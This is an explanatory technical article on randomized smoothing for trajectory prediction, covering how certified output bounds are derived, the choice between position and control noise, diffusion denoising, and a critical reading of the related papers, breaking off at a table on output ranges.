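# Randomized smoothing for trajectory prediction: how certified output bounds are derived and what they mean

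## What a trajectory predictor does and what a certificate promises

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where a pedestrian or vehicle will be over the next few seconds from where it has been over the last few. Self-driving cars and mobile robots need these forecasts to plan. For example, a car approaching a crossing has to choose a speed before the person at the kerb starts to cross. Most current predictors are neural networks trained on recorded paths, and small errors in the positions they receive can shift their forecasts by metres. Randomized smoothing limits that shift by running an existing predictor on many noisy copies of the same input and combining the forecasts into one. The combined forecast has a provable limit on how far it can move when the input is wrong by up to a chosen amount.

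### The forecasting task

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, worked out the method for pedestrians, and their setting serves as the running example. They used TrajNet++, a benchmark that puts several collections of annotated walking paths from crowded places into one format, with a fixed split between training and test data. The predictor receives 9 past positions of a person and returns the next 12. Those twelve steps cover 4.8 seconds, so one step lasts 0.4 seconds and the nine observed positions span 3.2. Each position is a pair of ground coordinates in metres, which makes the predictor a function from 18 numbers to 24:

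(x₋₈, y₋₈, …, x₀, y₀) → (x₁, y₁, …, x₁₂, y₁₂)

Many predictors also use the paths of nearby people, since pedestrians steer around one another. The basic version of the method keeps those paths fixed and varies only the 18 numbers for the person whose path is being predicted.

Two scores measure how good a forecast is. Write pₜ for the predicted position at step t and sₜ for the true one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between them averaged over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

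ADE = (1/12) · Σₜ ‖pₜ − sₜ‖  FDE = ‖p₁₂ − s₁₂‖

A forecast that drifts off course by another 10 centimetres at every step has an ADE of 0.65 m and an FDE of 1.2 m. Real systems have roughly similar errors. The four predictors that Bahari and colleagues tested, three neural networks and one set of hand-written rules, had FDEs between 1.12 and 1.25 m, so a miss of more than a metre after five seconds is normal even when the input is clean.

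A person at the kerb may cross or wait, and a single forecast can match only one of these outcomes or fall somewhere in between. Multi-modal predictors therefore output k alternative futures, called modes, and researchers usually score them by best-of-k, which counts only the mode closest to what happened. For EqMotion, one of the neural networks, Bahari and colleagues report an FDE of 1.13 m with a single future and 0.39 m with twenty (both after smoothing). Some of this gain is real, because separate modes can capture different behaviours, but some of it comes from the scoring rule, because picking the best of twenty requires knowing the true path, which a car does not know when it must brake.

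### Errors in the observed path

Researchers normally report ADE and FDE on the assumption that the observed positions are correct. Another driver may deliberately falsify those positions by driving a little oddly. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who drives near the self-driving car along a slightly altered path, computed in advance to mislead the predictor. The search for such a path requires no access to the model's internals, only a yes or no on whether each trial path succeeded. With position changes below 0.45 m, the attack made a vehicle's forecast show the wrong manoeuvre in 41 to 81 per cent of attempts.

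Attacks harm some models much more than others. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on two predictors, using recordings from German roundabouts and a perturbation limit of 0.25 m. The ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 0.116 m to 4.989 m, while that of ADAPT rose from 0.537 m to 0.655 m. Trajectron++ was more accurate on clean data but much less accurate under attack, so an ordinary accuracy score is a poor guide to how a predictor behaves on disturbed input.

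The observed path can also contain errors without an attacker. In a working vehicle, it comes from software that detects people in sensor data and links the detections over time into tracks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) note that positions jitter, detections drop out, and the software confuses which detection belongs to which person. They add that tracking errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, because the filters inside a tracker have inertia, and that most forecasting models nevertheless train on clean annotated paths. Bahari and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with a single scene, in which the path from an off-the-shelf tracker led to a forecast far from the one that the annotated path produced.

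The usual response is to harden the model, for instance by adding harmful perturbations found during training to the training data, and then to test it with attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the weakness of this approach for image classifiers. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. When Bahari and colleagues attacked the unsmoothed EqMotion with perturbations of at most 0.1 m in total, its FDE rose from 1.12 m to 1.73 m. The true worst case is therefore at least 1.73 m and may be higher by an unknown amount. A defence that lowered the FDE under this attack might have removed the weakness or only made it harder for that attack to find.

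A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can move the output past a stated limit.

### Randomized smoothing for image classifiers

One could try to prove such a ceiling by analysing the network itself. Cohen and colleagues reviewed these attempts in 2019 and found that the exact methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. The approximate methods needed less computation, but they either assumed particular architectures or needed heavy adaptation to new ones. Randomized smoothing avoids these problems by treating the model as a black box and only requires running it many times.

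For a classifier, randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, then runs the original classifier, called the base classifier, on the noisy copy. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common class. This majority vote defines a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

Suppose the winning class has probability p under the noise, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every altered version of the image, as long as the alteration is shorter than

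R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Length means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.32. The radius grows as the vote becomes more lopsided. With the same σ, R is about 0.06 for p = 0.6 and 0.58 for p = 0.99.

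The reason lies in the overlap between two clouds of noise. Altering the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old cloud and the new one largely coincide. The base classifier therefore receives much the same mix of copies as before, and the winning class can lose only so many votes. To find out how many, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst base classifier that is still consistent with p. It turns out to be one that cuts the space of images in two with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that the shift carries the cloud straight towards the losing side. For this classifier the winning probability after the shift is

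Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.2 is 0.8 standard deviations, and the vote falls from 90 per cent to about 68. At a shift of 0.32 it reaches 50 per cent and is no longer a majority. No other base classifier with the same p loses more of the vote than this one, so the radius is safe for all of them. It is also the largest radius that anyone can prove from p alone, since the actual classifier could be this worst case.

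The formula treats all rival classes as one class. When the runner-up is known to have a low probability q, the formula R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)) gives a somewhat larger radius. If q is 0.05, the radius is about 0.37 instead of 0.32.

Although the noise is Gaussian, the guarantee covers any change to the input of length less than R. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, and smoothing does not make the base classifier more robust. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies and accept a small, chosen probability that the certificate is wrong.

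Adding more noise can allow a larger radius, but it also lowers p, because the base classifier makes more mistakes on noisier images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67 per cent of test images correctly, and 49 per cent correctly with a certificate of radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, they could certify a radius of 3.0, but only for 12 per cent of the images, and the share labelled correctly, with or without a certificate, fell to 44 per cent.

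### From classes to coordinates

A majority vote does not work for trajectory forecasts. A predictor run on a hundred noisy copies of a path will probably return a hundred slightly different paths, so the most frequent output has no useful meaning. The obvious replacements for the vote are the mean and the median of the outputs.

The range of the output is a harder problem. The classifier proof relies on the probability of a class lying between 0 and 1, but a coordinate has no such limits. If one of a hundred forecasts lands 50 metres from the rest, it moves the mean by half a metre, and it might land much further away once the input shifts, however close together the other ninety-nine are. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Detection as Regression* with object detectors, which output the corner coordinates of a box around each object in an image. They concluded that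 a bound on the mean requires a known lowest and highest output, and becomes loose when these are far apart, whereas a bound on the median doesn't need them.

A class label is a single answer, while a forecast has 24 coordinates, or 480 if the predictor returns twenty modes. Chiang and colleagues treated each coordinate as the output of its own function and bounded it separately, and Bahari and colleagues do the same for paths. This keeps the mathematics simple because each bound concerns a single number.

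A classifier's certificate needs only one number, the radius, because a class either stays the same or changes. A forecast nearly always moves a little when its input moves, so its certificate needs two distances, one for the input and one for the output. The user can fix either and compute the other. Bahari and colleagues fix the input radius R and compute bounds on the output. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fixes a tolerated output error s and computes the radius. It checks whether the forecast for each noisy copy of the input stays within s of the true path. Each check gives a yes-or-no vote, so the classifier formula applies again. This method requires the true path, so it suits tests on recorded data, whereas a vehicle can compute output bounds while it drives.

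### Certified bounds, the certified box and its size

Let X be the observed path, f the base predictor and f̃ the smoothed predictor, whose output is the mean or median of the base predictor's outputs under noise. Let r be any perturbation of the 18 input numbers. A certificate with radius R supplies, for each output coordinate j, a lower bound LBⱼ and an upper bound UBⱼ such that

LBⱼ ≤ f̃ⱼ(X + r) ≤ UBⱼ for every r with ‖r‖ ≤ R

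These are the certified bounds. The certification radius, R, limits the change to the observed path as a whole, because ‖r‖ combines the changes in all 18 coordinates. Bahari and colleagues set R to 0.1 m, so one observed position may be off by up to 10 centimetres if the other eight are exact. If all nine are off by the same distance, each may be off by up to 10/√9, or about 3.3 centimetres.

At every predicted step the bounds on x and the bounds on y enclose a rectangle on the ground, the certified box. A forecast of 12 steps comes with 12 boxes, and Bahari and colleagues found that they grow towards the end of the forecast, where small differences in the input have had the longest time to spread. To state the size of the last box in one number they use the final bound half-diameter (FBD), which is half its diagonal. The last position occupies coordinates 23 and 24, so

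FBD = ½ · √[(UB₂₃ − LB₂₃)² + (UB₂₄ − LB₂₄)²]

A final box of 1.2 by 1.6 m has a diagonal of 2 m and an FBD of 1 m. This size is realistic, since Bahari and colleagues report an average FBD of 0.99 m and an FDE of 1.13 m for the smoothed EqMotion with a single future. They describe FBD as the distance from the forecast to the farthest point of the box, which matches the formula only when the forecast is at the centre of the box. Otherwise, the farthest corner is further away than the FBD.

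A predictor can have a small FBD and still forecast badly. One that ignored its input and always returned the same path would have an FBD of zero. Bahari and colleagues therefore pair FBD with Certified-FDE, the distance from the person's true final position to the farthest point of the final box. Certified-FDE grows when the box is large and when it is in the wrong place.

The certificate limits how far the forecast can move when the input contains errors. It doesn't guarantee that the person will walk inside the box, because a stable forecast can still be wrong. The average miss was 1.13 m and the average half-diagonal of the box was 0.99 m, so many of the pedestrians in the test data probably ended up outside their box.

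### Origins of the method

Randomized smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, and then Bai Li and colleagues, proved the first guarantees, which Cohen and colleagues replaced in 2019 with the exact radius given above. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues extended the method from classes to numbers and introduced the median variant. Bahari and colleagues applied both variants to pedestrian paths in a March 2024 paper, revised for the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. Three more papers on trajectories followed in 2026. Schumann and colleagues applied smoothing to vehicle forecasts and measured how well it withstood attacks, but computed no certificates. They present the application as new, apparently unaware of the earlier work. Zhang and colleagues added the certificate with a fixed tolerated error. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic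 Prediction Functions*, by Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, addresses cases such as a car that may either turn or wait, where a single average describes neither course. It smooths each group of similar futures separately and certifies a lower limit on the probability that the output falls inside one of several boxes.

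## Adding noise to the observed path and filtering it out again

A smoothed forecast starts with n noisy copies of the observed path. For each copy, a program draws 18 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds one of them to each coordinate:

Xᵢ = X + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I), for i = 1, …, n

The identity matrix I means that the noise has the same variance in every coordinate and is independent across coordinates. The program then runs the base predictor on every copy, which gives n forecasts f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ), and takes their mean or median coordinate by coordinate. Using random draws in place of an exact calculation is called Monte Carlo sampling. The same n forecasts are also used to compute the bounds. Bahari and colleagues use n = 100, R = 0.1 m and σ between 0.08 and 0.4 m, a range they chose by experiment so that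 the smoothed models still forecast well.

Noise of this size changes a path considerably. Suppose a person walks along the x-axis at a steady 1.25 m/s, covering 0.5 m in each 0.4-second time step. The last two observed positions are (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0). With σ = 0.2 m, one noisy copy might place them at (−0.68, 0.05) and (0.13, −0.21). The person then seems to have moved at 2.1 m/s over the last time step and to have veered about 18 degrees to the right. In another copy, the same person may seem to be almost standing still. A predictor that relies on recent speed and heading will return a different forecast for each copy, and over 4.8 seconds the forecasts can drift much further apart than the noisy positions.

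A graphics processor can handle a hundred copies in parallel, so running the predictor on all of them takes much less than a hundred times as long as running it once. On one NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090, Bahari and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds for an ordinary EqMotion forecast and 0.1 seconds for a smoothed one. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.4 m in the additional 0.03 seconds. Computing time still grows with n, and a hundred copies only approximate the true mean or median, so a bound computed from them cannot be entirely certain. Zhang and colleagues use 10,000 copies per path in their main experiments, which they limited to 500 test samples because of the time sampling takes.

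### The size of the noise and the size of the certified error

R and σ are both in metres, but R, here 0.1 m, limits the error in the observed path as a whole, while σ is the typical size of the noise in each of the path's 18 coordinates. The length of the whole noise vector is therefore close to σ√18. For σ = 0.2 m this is about 0.85 m, more than eight times the largest error that the certificate covers.

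The size of the noise in the direction of the perturbation r matters more than its total length. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so one can rotate the 18 axes until the first one points along r. Along this axis, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. Along the 17 others, the noisy copies of X and those of X + r have the same distribution, so only a copy's position on the first axis can help identify whether it came from X or from X + r. On that axis, the centers of the two clouds of copies are ‖r‖/σ standard deviations apart. The table gives this distance for ‖r‖ = R = 0.1 m and the share of the two clouds that overlaps.

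| σ | Typical length of the noise | R/σ | Overlap of the two clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | 0.34 m | 1.25 | 53% |
| 0.2 m | 0.85 m | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.4 m | 1.70 m | 0.25 | 90% |

The ratio R/σ limits how much the share of forecasts with any given property can change. If 90 per cent of the forecasts for the noisy copies of X end on the road, then by the formula for the worst-case classifier, the smallest possible share after a perturbation of R = 0.1 m is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − R/σ). This is 51 per cent for σ = 0.08 m, 78 per cent for σ = 0.2 m and 85 per cent for σ = 0.4 m.

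R depends on how large the errors in the observed path are likely to be in the application, while σ is a setting that the developer can tune. A larger σ brings the two clouds closer together and tends to tighten the bounds, but it also feeds the predictor less realistic paths. In the experiments by Bahari and colleagues, smoothing with the smallest σ raised the FDE by 1 to 6 per cent, depending on the predictor, and larger values raised it further. With enough noise, the copies contain almost no information about what the person did, and the bounds are tight only because the forecast barely responds to the observed path.

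### Why Gaussian noise covers errors of any kind

Bahari and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both point out that the guarantee doesn't depend on the errors being Gaussian. The program generates the noise ε, so its distribution is known exactly and the overlap between the two clouds can be calculated. The perturbation r, whether it came from a faulty sensor, a tracker or an attacker, is a fixed list of 18 numbers by the time the path arrives, and the overlap depends only on the length of r.

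The certificate makes no assumption about how likely any r is. It covers even an r chosen with full knowledge of the predictor and σ, as long as the program draws its noise independently of that choice. Bahari and colleagues contrast this with TrajPAC, an earlier verification method that fits a linear model to the predictor's behaviour around one input. The linear model depends on the kind of noise used to fit it, so the result may not hold for other kinds. They also say TrajPAC often needed more than 30,000 samples.

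The guarantee doesn't apply to errors larger than R, though, and random errors rarely have a fixed limit. Suppose a very good sensor makes independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 m in each coordinate. The error in the whole path then has a typical length of 0.085 m, which is within the certified radius of 0.1 m, but about one path in eight will have an error longer than that radius. With errors of 0.1 m per coordinate, the typical length is 0.42 m, and practically every path falls outside the radius.

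### Noise on positions and noise on controls

Independent noise on every position creates a further problem for vehicles. In the vehicle experiments of Figueiredo and colleagues, a predictor receives ten past positions recorded 0.1 s apart. Position noise with σ = 0.25 m then causes an error of about 3.5 m/s in the apparent speed in each direction, and about 61 m/s², or six times the acceleration of gravity, in the apparent acceleration. No car can drive such a path, and a predictor trained on real driving has never received one.

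Schumann and colleagues compare adding noise to positions with adding it to the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration. For the second method, they work out the sequence of controls U that produces the observed path X, add Gaussian noise ε to it, and use a motion model M to turn the starting state and noisy controls back into positions. The predictor then receives M(U + ε) instead of X + ε. They expected these paths to contain fewer impossible manoeuvres, such as extremely sharp turns, and so to degrade forecasts less when the predictor relies on realistic motion.

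To compare the two kinds of noise fairly, they had to match their sizes. Noise in the acceleration accumulates, because a change in acceleration alters every later speed and position. If each acceleration has an error with standard deviation σₐ, then after H steps of length Δt the position error has a variance of roughly σₐ² · Δt⁴ · H³/3. Setting this equal to σ² gives the formula that Schumann and colleagues use:

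σₐ = σ · √3 / (√(H³) · Δt²)

For ten positions recorded at ten per second, a σ of 0.25 m corresponds to an acceleration of about 1.4 m/s², an ordinary change of speed. A σ of 1 m corresponds to 5.5 m/s², closer to emergency braking. This match holds only at the end of the observed path, because acceleration shifts earlier positions less and the first one not at all. Schumann and colleagues caution that they cannot guarantee that the comparison is valid.

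The choice between position noise and control noise also determines what a certificate would mean, because a certificate always concerns the quantities that received the noise. With control noise, R would limit the change in the controls. If a single recorded position is 10 centimetres off and the others are exact, the error is 0.4 standard deviations long under position noise of 0.25 m. To reproduce this error through the controls, the car would have to accelerate by an additional 10 m/s², brake by 20 and accelerate by 10 again. This change is about 18 standard deviations long, which is too large for any useful certificate to cover. By contrast, if the car accelerates by an additional 0.3 m/s² throughout, its last observed position shifts by about 12 centimetres, and the change is around 0.7 standard deviations long whether it is measured in positions or in controls.

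A certificate for controls would therefore be more useful against an attacker, who has to drive the altered path, than against a tracker that misplaces one detection. It would also treat the starting position and speed as exact, since these receive no noise. Figueiredo and colleagues have computed such certificates for TrajFlow, a vehicle predictor. Its input is the acceleration and curvature (how sharply the path bends) for each of the nine transitions between ten positions, or 18 numbers in all. The certified radius combines these two quantities, which have different units, so its meaning depends on how one scales them against each other, and it has no fixed equivalent in centimetres.

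### How well the two kinds of noise withstand attacks

Schumann and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on the predictors Trajectron++ and ADAPT, using two datasets in which another car crosses the self-driving car's route. In L-GAP, recorded in a driving simulator, the other car turns left in front of oncoming traffic. In rounD, recorded at German roundabouts, it enters the roundabout ahead of the self-driving car. The smoothed forecast was the mean of N = 20 forecasts, with σ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m.

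The attacks had limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m and followed a method that Schumann had developed with other co-authors in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025). The search starts from the recorded path and changes the controls in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the forecast error. After every step, it pulls the result back into the permitted range. The method also keeps the recorded future physically reachable from the altered past. Without this condition, a large forecast error might not reflect a weakness in the predictor, because a car with the altered past could not have made the recorded turn.

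On rounD, they also trained versions of both predictors on noisy paths. They added new noise to each path once per pass through the training data, so training took no more computation than usual. The table shows some of the resulting ADEs on rounD, in metres, for clean data and for attacks limited to 0.25 m.

| Smoothing | Trajectron++, clean | Trajectron++, attacked | ADAPT, clean | ADAPT, attacked |
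|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 0.537 | 0.655 |
| Position noise, σ = 0.25 m | 0.341 | 1.405 | 1.504 | 1.582 |
| Control noise, σ = 0.25 m | 0.533 | 2.822 | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| Control noise, σ = 1 m | 0.793 | 10.604 | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Position noise, σ = 0.25 m, also in training | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.174 | 1.185 |
| Control noise, σ = 0.25 m, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 0.647 | 0.669 |
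| Control noise, σ = 1 m, also in training | 0.916 | 0.892 | 1.924 | 1.915 |

Trajectron++ did best with control noise in both training and forecasting, which cut its error under attack from 4.989 to 0.487 m. Even with an attack limit of 1 m, the error fell from 6.335 to 1.104 m. But strong control noise without retraining raised the error to 10.604 m, more than twice that of the unsmoothed model. Retraining with the strong noise removed the effect of the attack but made the error on clean data eight times as large. The retrained model probably makes little use of the observed motion, so attacks on that motion do not affect it, but its forecasts are also much less accurate.

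ADAPT showed almost the reverse pattern. Mild control noise without retraining improved its forecasts on both clean and attacked data, but retraining with this noise made them slightly worse than no smoothing. Position noise nearly tripled its clean error, and on L-GAP, 1 m of this noise raised the error from 1.169 to 6.576 m. For Trajectron++ on L-GAP, even the best smoothing setting barely changed the error under the mildest attack, with 0.637 m compared to 0.663 m without smoothing.

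Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness and reduces accuracy on clean data only marginally, if at all. The robustness claim holds in a limited sense, since for each predictor they found one setting that helped under every attack on both datasets. This was position noise for Trajectron++ and control noise for ADAPT, both with σ = 0.25 m and without retraining. The accuracy claim doesn't fit Trajectron++ on rounD, where every smoothed version had at least 2.6 times the original's error on clean data. Their discussion of the results mentions this exception, but their conclusion doesn't. Drivable noise paths seem to help only some predictors, so a developer would have to test both kinds of noise on the model in question.

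Schumann and colleagues also do not specify whether the attacks targeted the smoothed model. They state only that the search maximised the ADE "of the prediction model". If they computed the attacks on the unsmoothed predictor and replayed them on the smoothed one, the results show only that smoothing disrupts attacks designed for a different model. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could search for a change that does harm on average over many noise draws, and might do more damage.

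Some of the results suggest that the attacks were replayed on the smoothed model. For ADAPT on L-GAP with position noise of 1 m, the error fell from 6.576 m on clean data to 5.716 m under the strongest attack. A search that starts from the clean path and tries to increase the smoothed model's error should seldom end with a lower error than it started with, although the randomness of the smoothing could mislead it. In later work on a drone controller, Figueiredo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, did attack the smoothed model directly, averaging over 64 random draws to evaluate each candidate attack.

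Because Schumann and colleagues computed no certificates, their results also leave open whether existing guarantees would give useful limits for trajectories.

### Denoising before the forecast

Training on noisy paths accustoms a predictor to noise, but it requires access to the training process and changes the predictor itself. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2020, avoids both. It places a second model, the denoiser h, in front of the original predictor g. Each noisy copy passes through h, which removes some of the noise, and only then reaches g. The function that smoothing works on is now the combination

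f(X) = g(h(X))

The certificate still holds after the noise is filtered out, because it depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of X and those of X + r, and processing the copies afterwards cannot make the two sets easier to tell apart. The proof treats f as a black box, so f can consist of a denoiser followed by a predictor. The certificate covers both as one function, and the denoiser needs no guarantee of its own. A poor denoiser can make the forecasts worse and the bounds wider, but the bounds remain valid.

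A very simple predictor illustrates how much a denoiser can gain. Suppose that g repeats the person's last observed step twelve times. The final x-coordinate is then

x₁₂ = x₀ + 12 · (x₀ − x₋₁) = 13x₀ − 12x₋₁

An error of total length R in the observed path can move this value by up to √(13² + 12²) · R, or 17.7R, which is 1.77 m for R = 0.1 m. Smoothing alone doesn't reduce this figure, because the predictor is linear, so its mean and median under noise equal its original output. Now let h fit a straight line at constant speed through all nine positions before g extends it. The forecast then depends on nine positions with small weights instead of two with large ones, so the same error can move it by at most 2.1R, or 0.21 m. However, h also straightens the path of a person who really is turning.

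If h could restore the original path perfectly, g would forecast as accurately as on clean data, but no denoiser can do this. With σ = 0.2 m, the distributions of noisy copies of two paths 0.1 m apart overlap by 80 per cent, so it is often impossible to tell which path a given copy came from. A denoiser can only use the fact that people walk in fairly smooth lines at fairly steady speeds, while independent noise jumps back and forth. A sudden sidestep of 0.2 m looks much like this noise, so a denoiser may well remove it.

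### The diffusion denoiser

The 2025 version of the method uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to reverse a gradual process that turns data into noise. Bahari and colleagues use a small network with four convolution layers, which combine each position with its neighbours in time, and two linear layers. They train it only on walking paths, independently of the predictor, so the same denoiser can be used with any predictor that has the same input format.

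During training, the program takes a clean path x₀, picks a number of steps t, and adds a little Gaussian noise at each step. In the usual notation for diffusion models, one step is

xₛ = √(1 − βₛ) · xₛ₋₁ + √βₛ · z

where z is fresh noise with standard deviation 1, and βₛ controls how much of it enters at step s. In this denoiser β rises linearly from step to step. The network receives the noisy path xₜ and learns to predict all the noise that has accumulated in it.

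The noise level of each copy to be cleaned for smoothing is known, because the program added the noise itself with standard deviation σ. The denoiser first finds the step t at which the training process would have produced the same noise level. After t steps, that process has multiplied the original path by √a, where a is the product of all the values (1 − βₛ) so far, and has added noise with standard deviation √(1 − a). Relative to the path, the noise level is √((1 − a)/a). For σ = 0.2, with coordinates in metres, the matching step is the one where a is about 0.96. The program multiplies the copy by √a, and the network estimates the noise. The program subtracts part of this estimate to obtain xₜ₋₁, then repeats the estimation and subtraction until it reaches x₀. The predictor receives x₀ as if it were an ordinary observed path.

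Many diffusion models add fresh randomness during these backward steps. The approach would still be valid, because one can calculate the probabilities over both sources of randomness together, as Figueiredo and colleagues do for predictors with random outputs.

### What denoising achieves

Bahari and colleagues compared their denoiser with three standard filters. A moving average replaces each position with the mean of its neighbours. A Wiener filter smooths the path according to the estimated strength of the signal relative to the noise. The third fits a degree-four polynomial to the path. The team added noise at three levels and measured how much remained after each method, in metres.

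| Noise added | Left by polynomial | Left by moving average | Left by Wiener filter | Left by diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The diffusion denoiser leaves about 60 per cent of the noise at the two higher levels. Even for a person who walks perfectly straight at constant speed, a straight-line fit would leave 47 per cent, so a large remainder is unavoidable with only nine positions. The denoiser beats the Wiener filter, a technique from the 1940s, by 2 centimetres at the higher levels, and the two are equal after rounding at the lowest.

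The denoiser's effect on the certified bounds is much larger than these differences. Bahari and colleagues compared the smoothed EqMotion with and without a denoiser at equal accuracy, choosing σ for each version to give the same FDE. At an FDE of 1.2 m, the FBD was 1.20 m without the denoiser and 0.78 m with it. At 1.3 m, it was 0.96 m without and 0.65 m with, and at 1.4 m, 0.80 m without and 0.57 m with. The denoiser shrank the final box by roughly 30 to 35 per cent, probably because the forecasts for the noisy copies lie closer together and because the predictor can tolerate a larger σ before it reaches the same FDE, which lowers R/σ.

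However, it is unclear which denoiser produced these figures. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter, not a diffusion model, yet all six FBD values in the same comparison are identical to those in the 2025 version. Other results also match to the last digit, including the Certified-FDE of three smoothed predictors and the σ of 0.28 m at which the smoothed EqMotion reaches an FBD of 0.72 m. The FBD with several modes changed, but the rule for choosing the mode also changed.

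Since the two denoisers leave different amounts of noise, at least some of the figures should differ in the second decimal. The match may be a coincidence, or the later version may repeat results obtained with the Wiener filter. Either way, the comparison supports the claim that denoising tightens the bounds considerably, but it doesn't show that a diffusion model tightens them more than a Wiener filter, which is simpler and needs no training. The measured run time of 0.1 seconds raises a similar doubt, because the 2024 version already gave "less than 0.1 seconds" for a method without the repeated denoising steps.

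The 2025 version adds a test of whether denoising helps a robot that acts on the forecasts. In a simulator where a robot has to cross a crowd of pedestrians, Bahari and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes steered by an existing expert policy and trained a model to imitate it. With exact observations, the robot collided in 13.1 per cent of episodes. Noise of size 0.2 raised this to 21.0 per cent, and the diffusion denoiser lowered it to 15.1 per cent, reversing about three quarters of the increase. The robot's reward, a score for its overall performance, fell from 0.272 to 0.230 with noise and rose to 0.263 with denoising.

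This is encouraging for the denoiser, but the test involved neither smoothing nor certified bounds. The denoiser also learned to remove noise that is independent from one position to the next, whereas tracking errors tend to persist, as Da Silva Martins and colleagues noted. A path that is consistently 20 centimetres too far to the left has no such independent noise to remove.

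## Averaging the predictions: the mean and its bound

In mean smoothing, the smoothed predictor is the average forecast over all possible noise:

f̃ⱼ(X) = E[fⱼ(X + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The bound derived here applies to this exact average, and estimating the average by sampling adds further error. Each coordinate has its own bound, so we can consider just one, such as the x-coordinate of the last predicted position, and omit the index j.

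The bound requires that the base predictor's output always lies between a lowest value l and a highest value u. Suppose the final x-coordinate stays between −10 and 10 m, measured from the person's last observed position. This is a plausible range, since a person walking at 2 m/s covers 9.6 m in 4.8 seconds. Suppose also that the smoothed forecast is 2 m, with σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m. The calculation then has four steps:

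1. Rescale the smoothed value to lie between 0 and 1, using q = (f̃(X) − l)/(u − l). Here q is 12/20, or 0.6.
2. Turn q into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253.
3. Subtract and add R/σ, the most by which a perturbation of length R can change this number. With R/σ = 0.5, the results are −0.247 and 0.753.
4. Apply Φ, which gives 0.403 and 0.774, and convert these values back to metres. The certified bounds are −1.95 m and 5.49 m.

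In one line each, the bounds are

LB = l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − R/σ)
UB = l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ)

Chiang and colleagues stated this result for regression models in general, and Bahari and colleagues apply it to paths. Only the third step needs a proof.

### The lemma behind the third step

The lemma applies to any function with values between 0 and 1. If the function is smoothed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and Φ⁻¹ is applied to the result, the final value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input change. A function whose rate of change is limited in this way is called Lipschitz. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) proves the lemma for σ = 1, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) independently proves it for any σ.

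The limit comes from the same worst case as in the proof for classifiers. Among all functions with a smoothed value of 0.6, the one whose smoothed value rises fastest in the direction of r is a step function. It equals 1 beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to r and 0 behind it, and 60 per cent of the noisy copies lie beyond the boundary.

Salman, Li and colleagues prove with an exchange argument that no other function's average rises faster. Any other function with the same average must be below 1 somewhere beyond the boundary and above 0 somewhere behind it. Moving some of its value from behind the boundary to beyond it keeps the average at 0.6 but makes the average rise faster, so no such function can be the fastest.

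For the step function, the boundary lies 0.253 standard deviations behind the centre of the cloud, and moving the input by R adds R/σ to this distance. Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed value therefore changes by exactly R/σ, and for any other function it changes by at most R/σ.

### Where the width comes from

In forecasting terms, the step function is a predictor that returns 10 m for 60 per cent of the noisy copies and −10 m for the other 40 per cent. Its mean is 2 m. A perturbation of 0.1 m can raise the share at 10 m to 77 per cent, which moves the mean to 5.49 m. No sensible predictor behaves like this, but the formula uses only the mean and the allowed output range, so it gives the same bounds for a predictor with a mean of 2 m whose forecasts all lie between 1.9 and 2.1 m.

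The table shows what happens to the bounds when only the range changes.

| Range of the output | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
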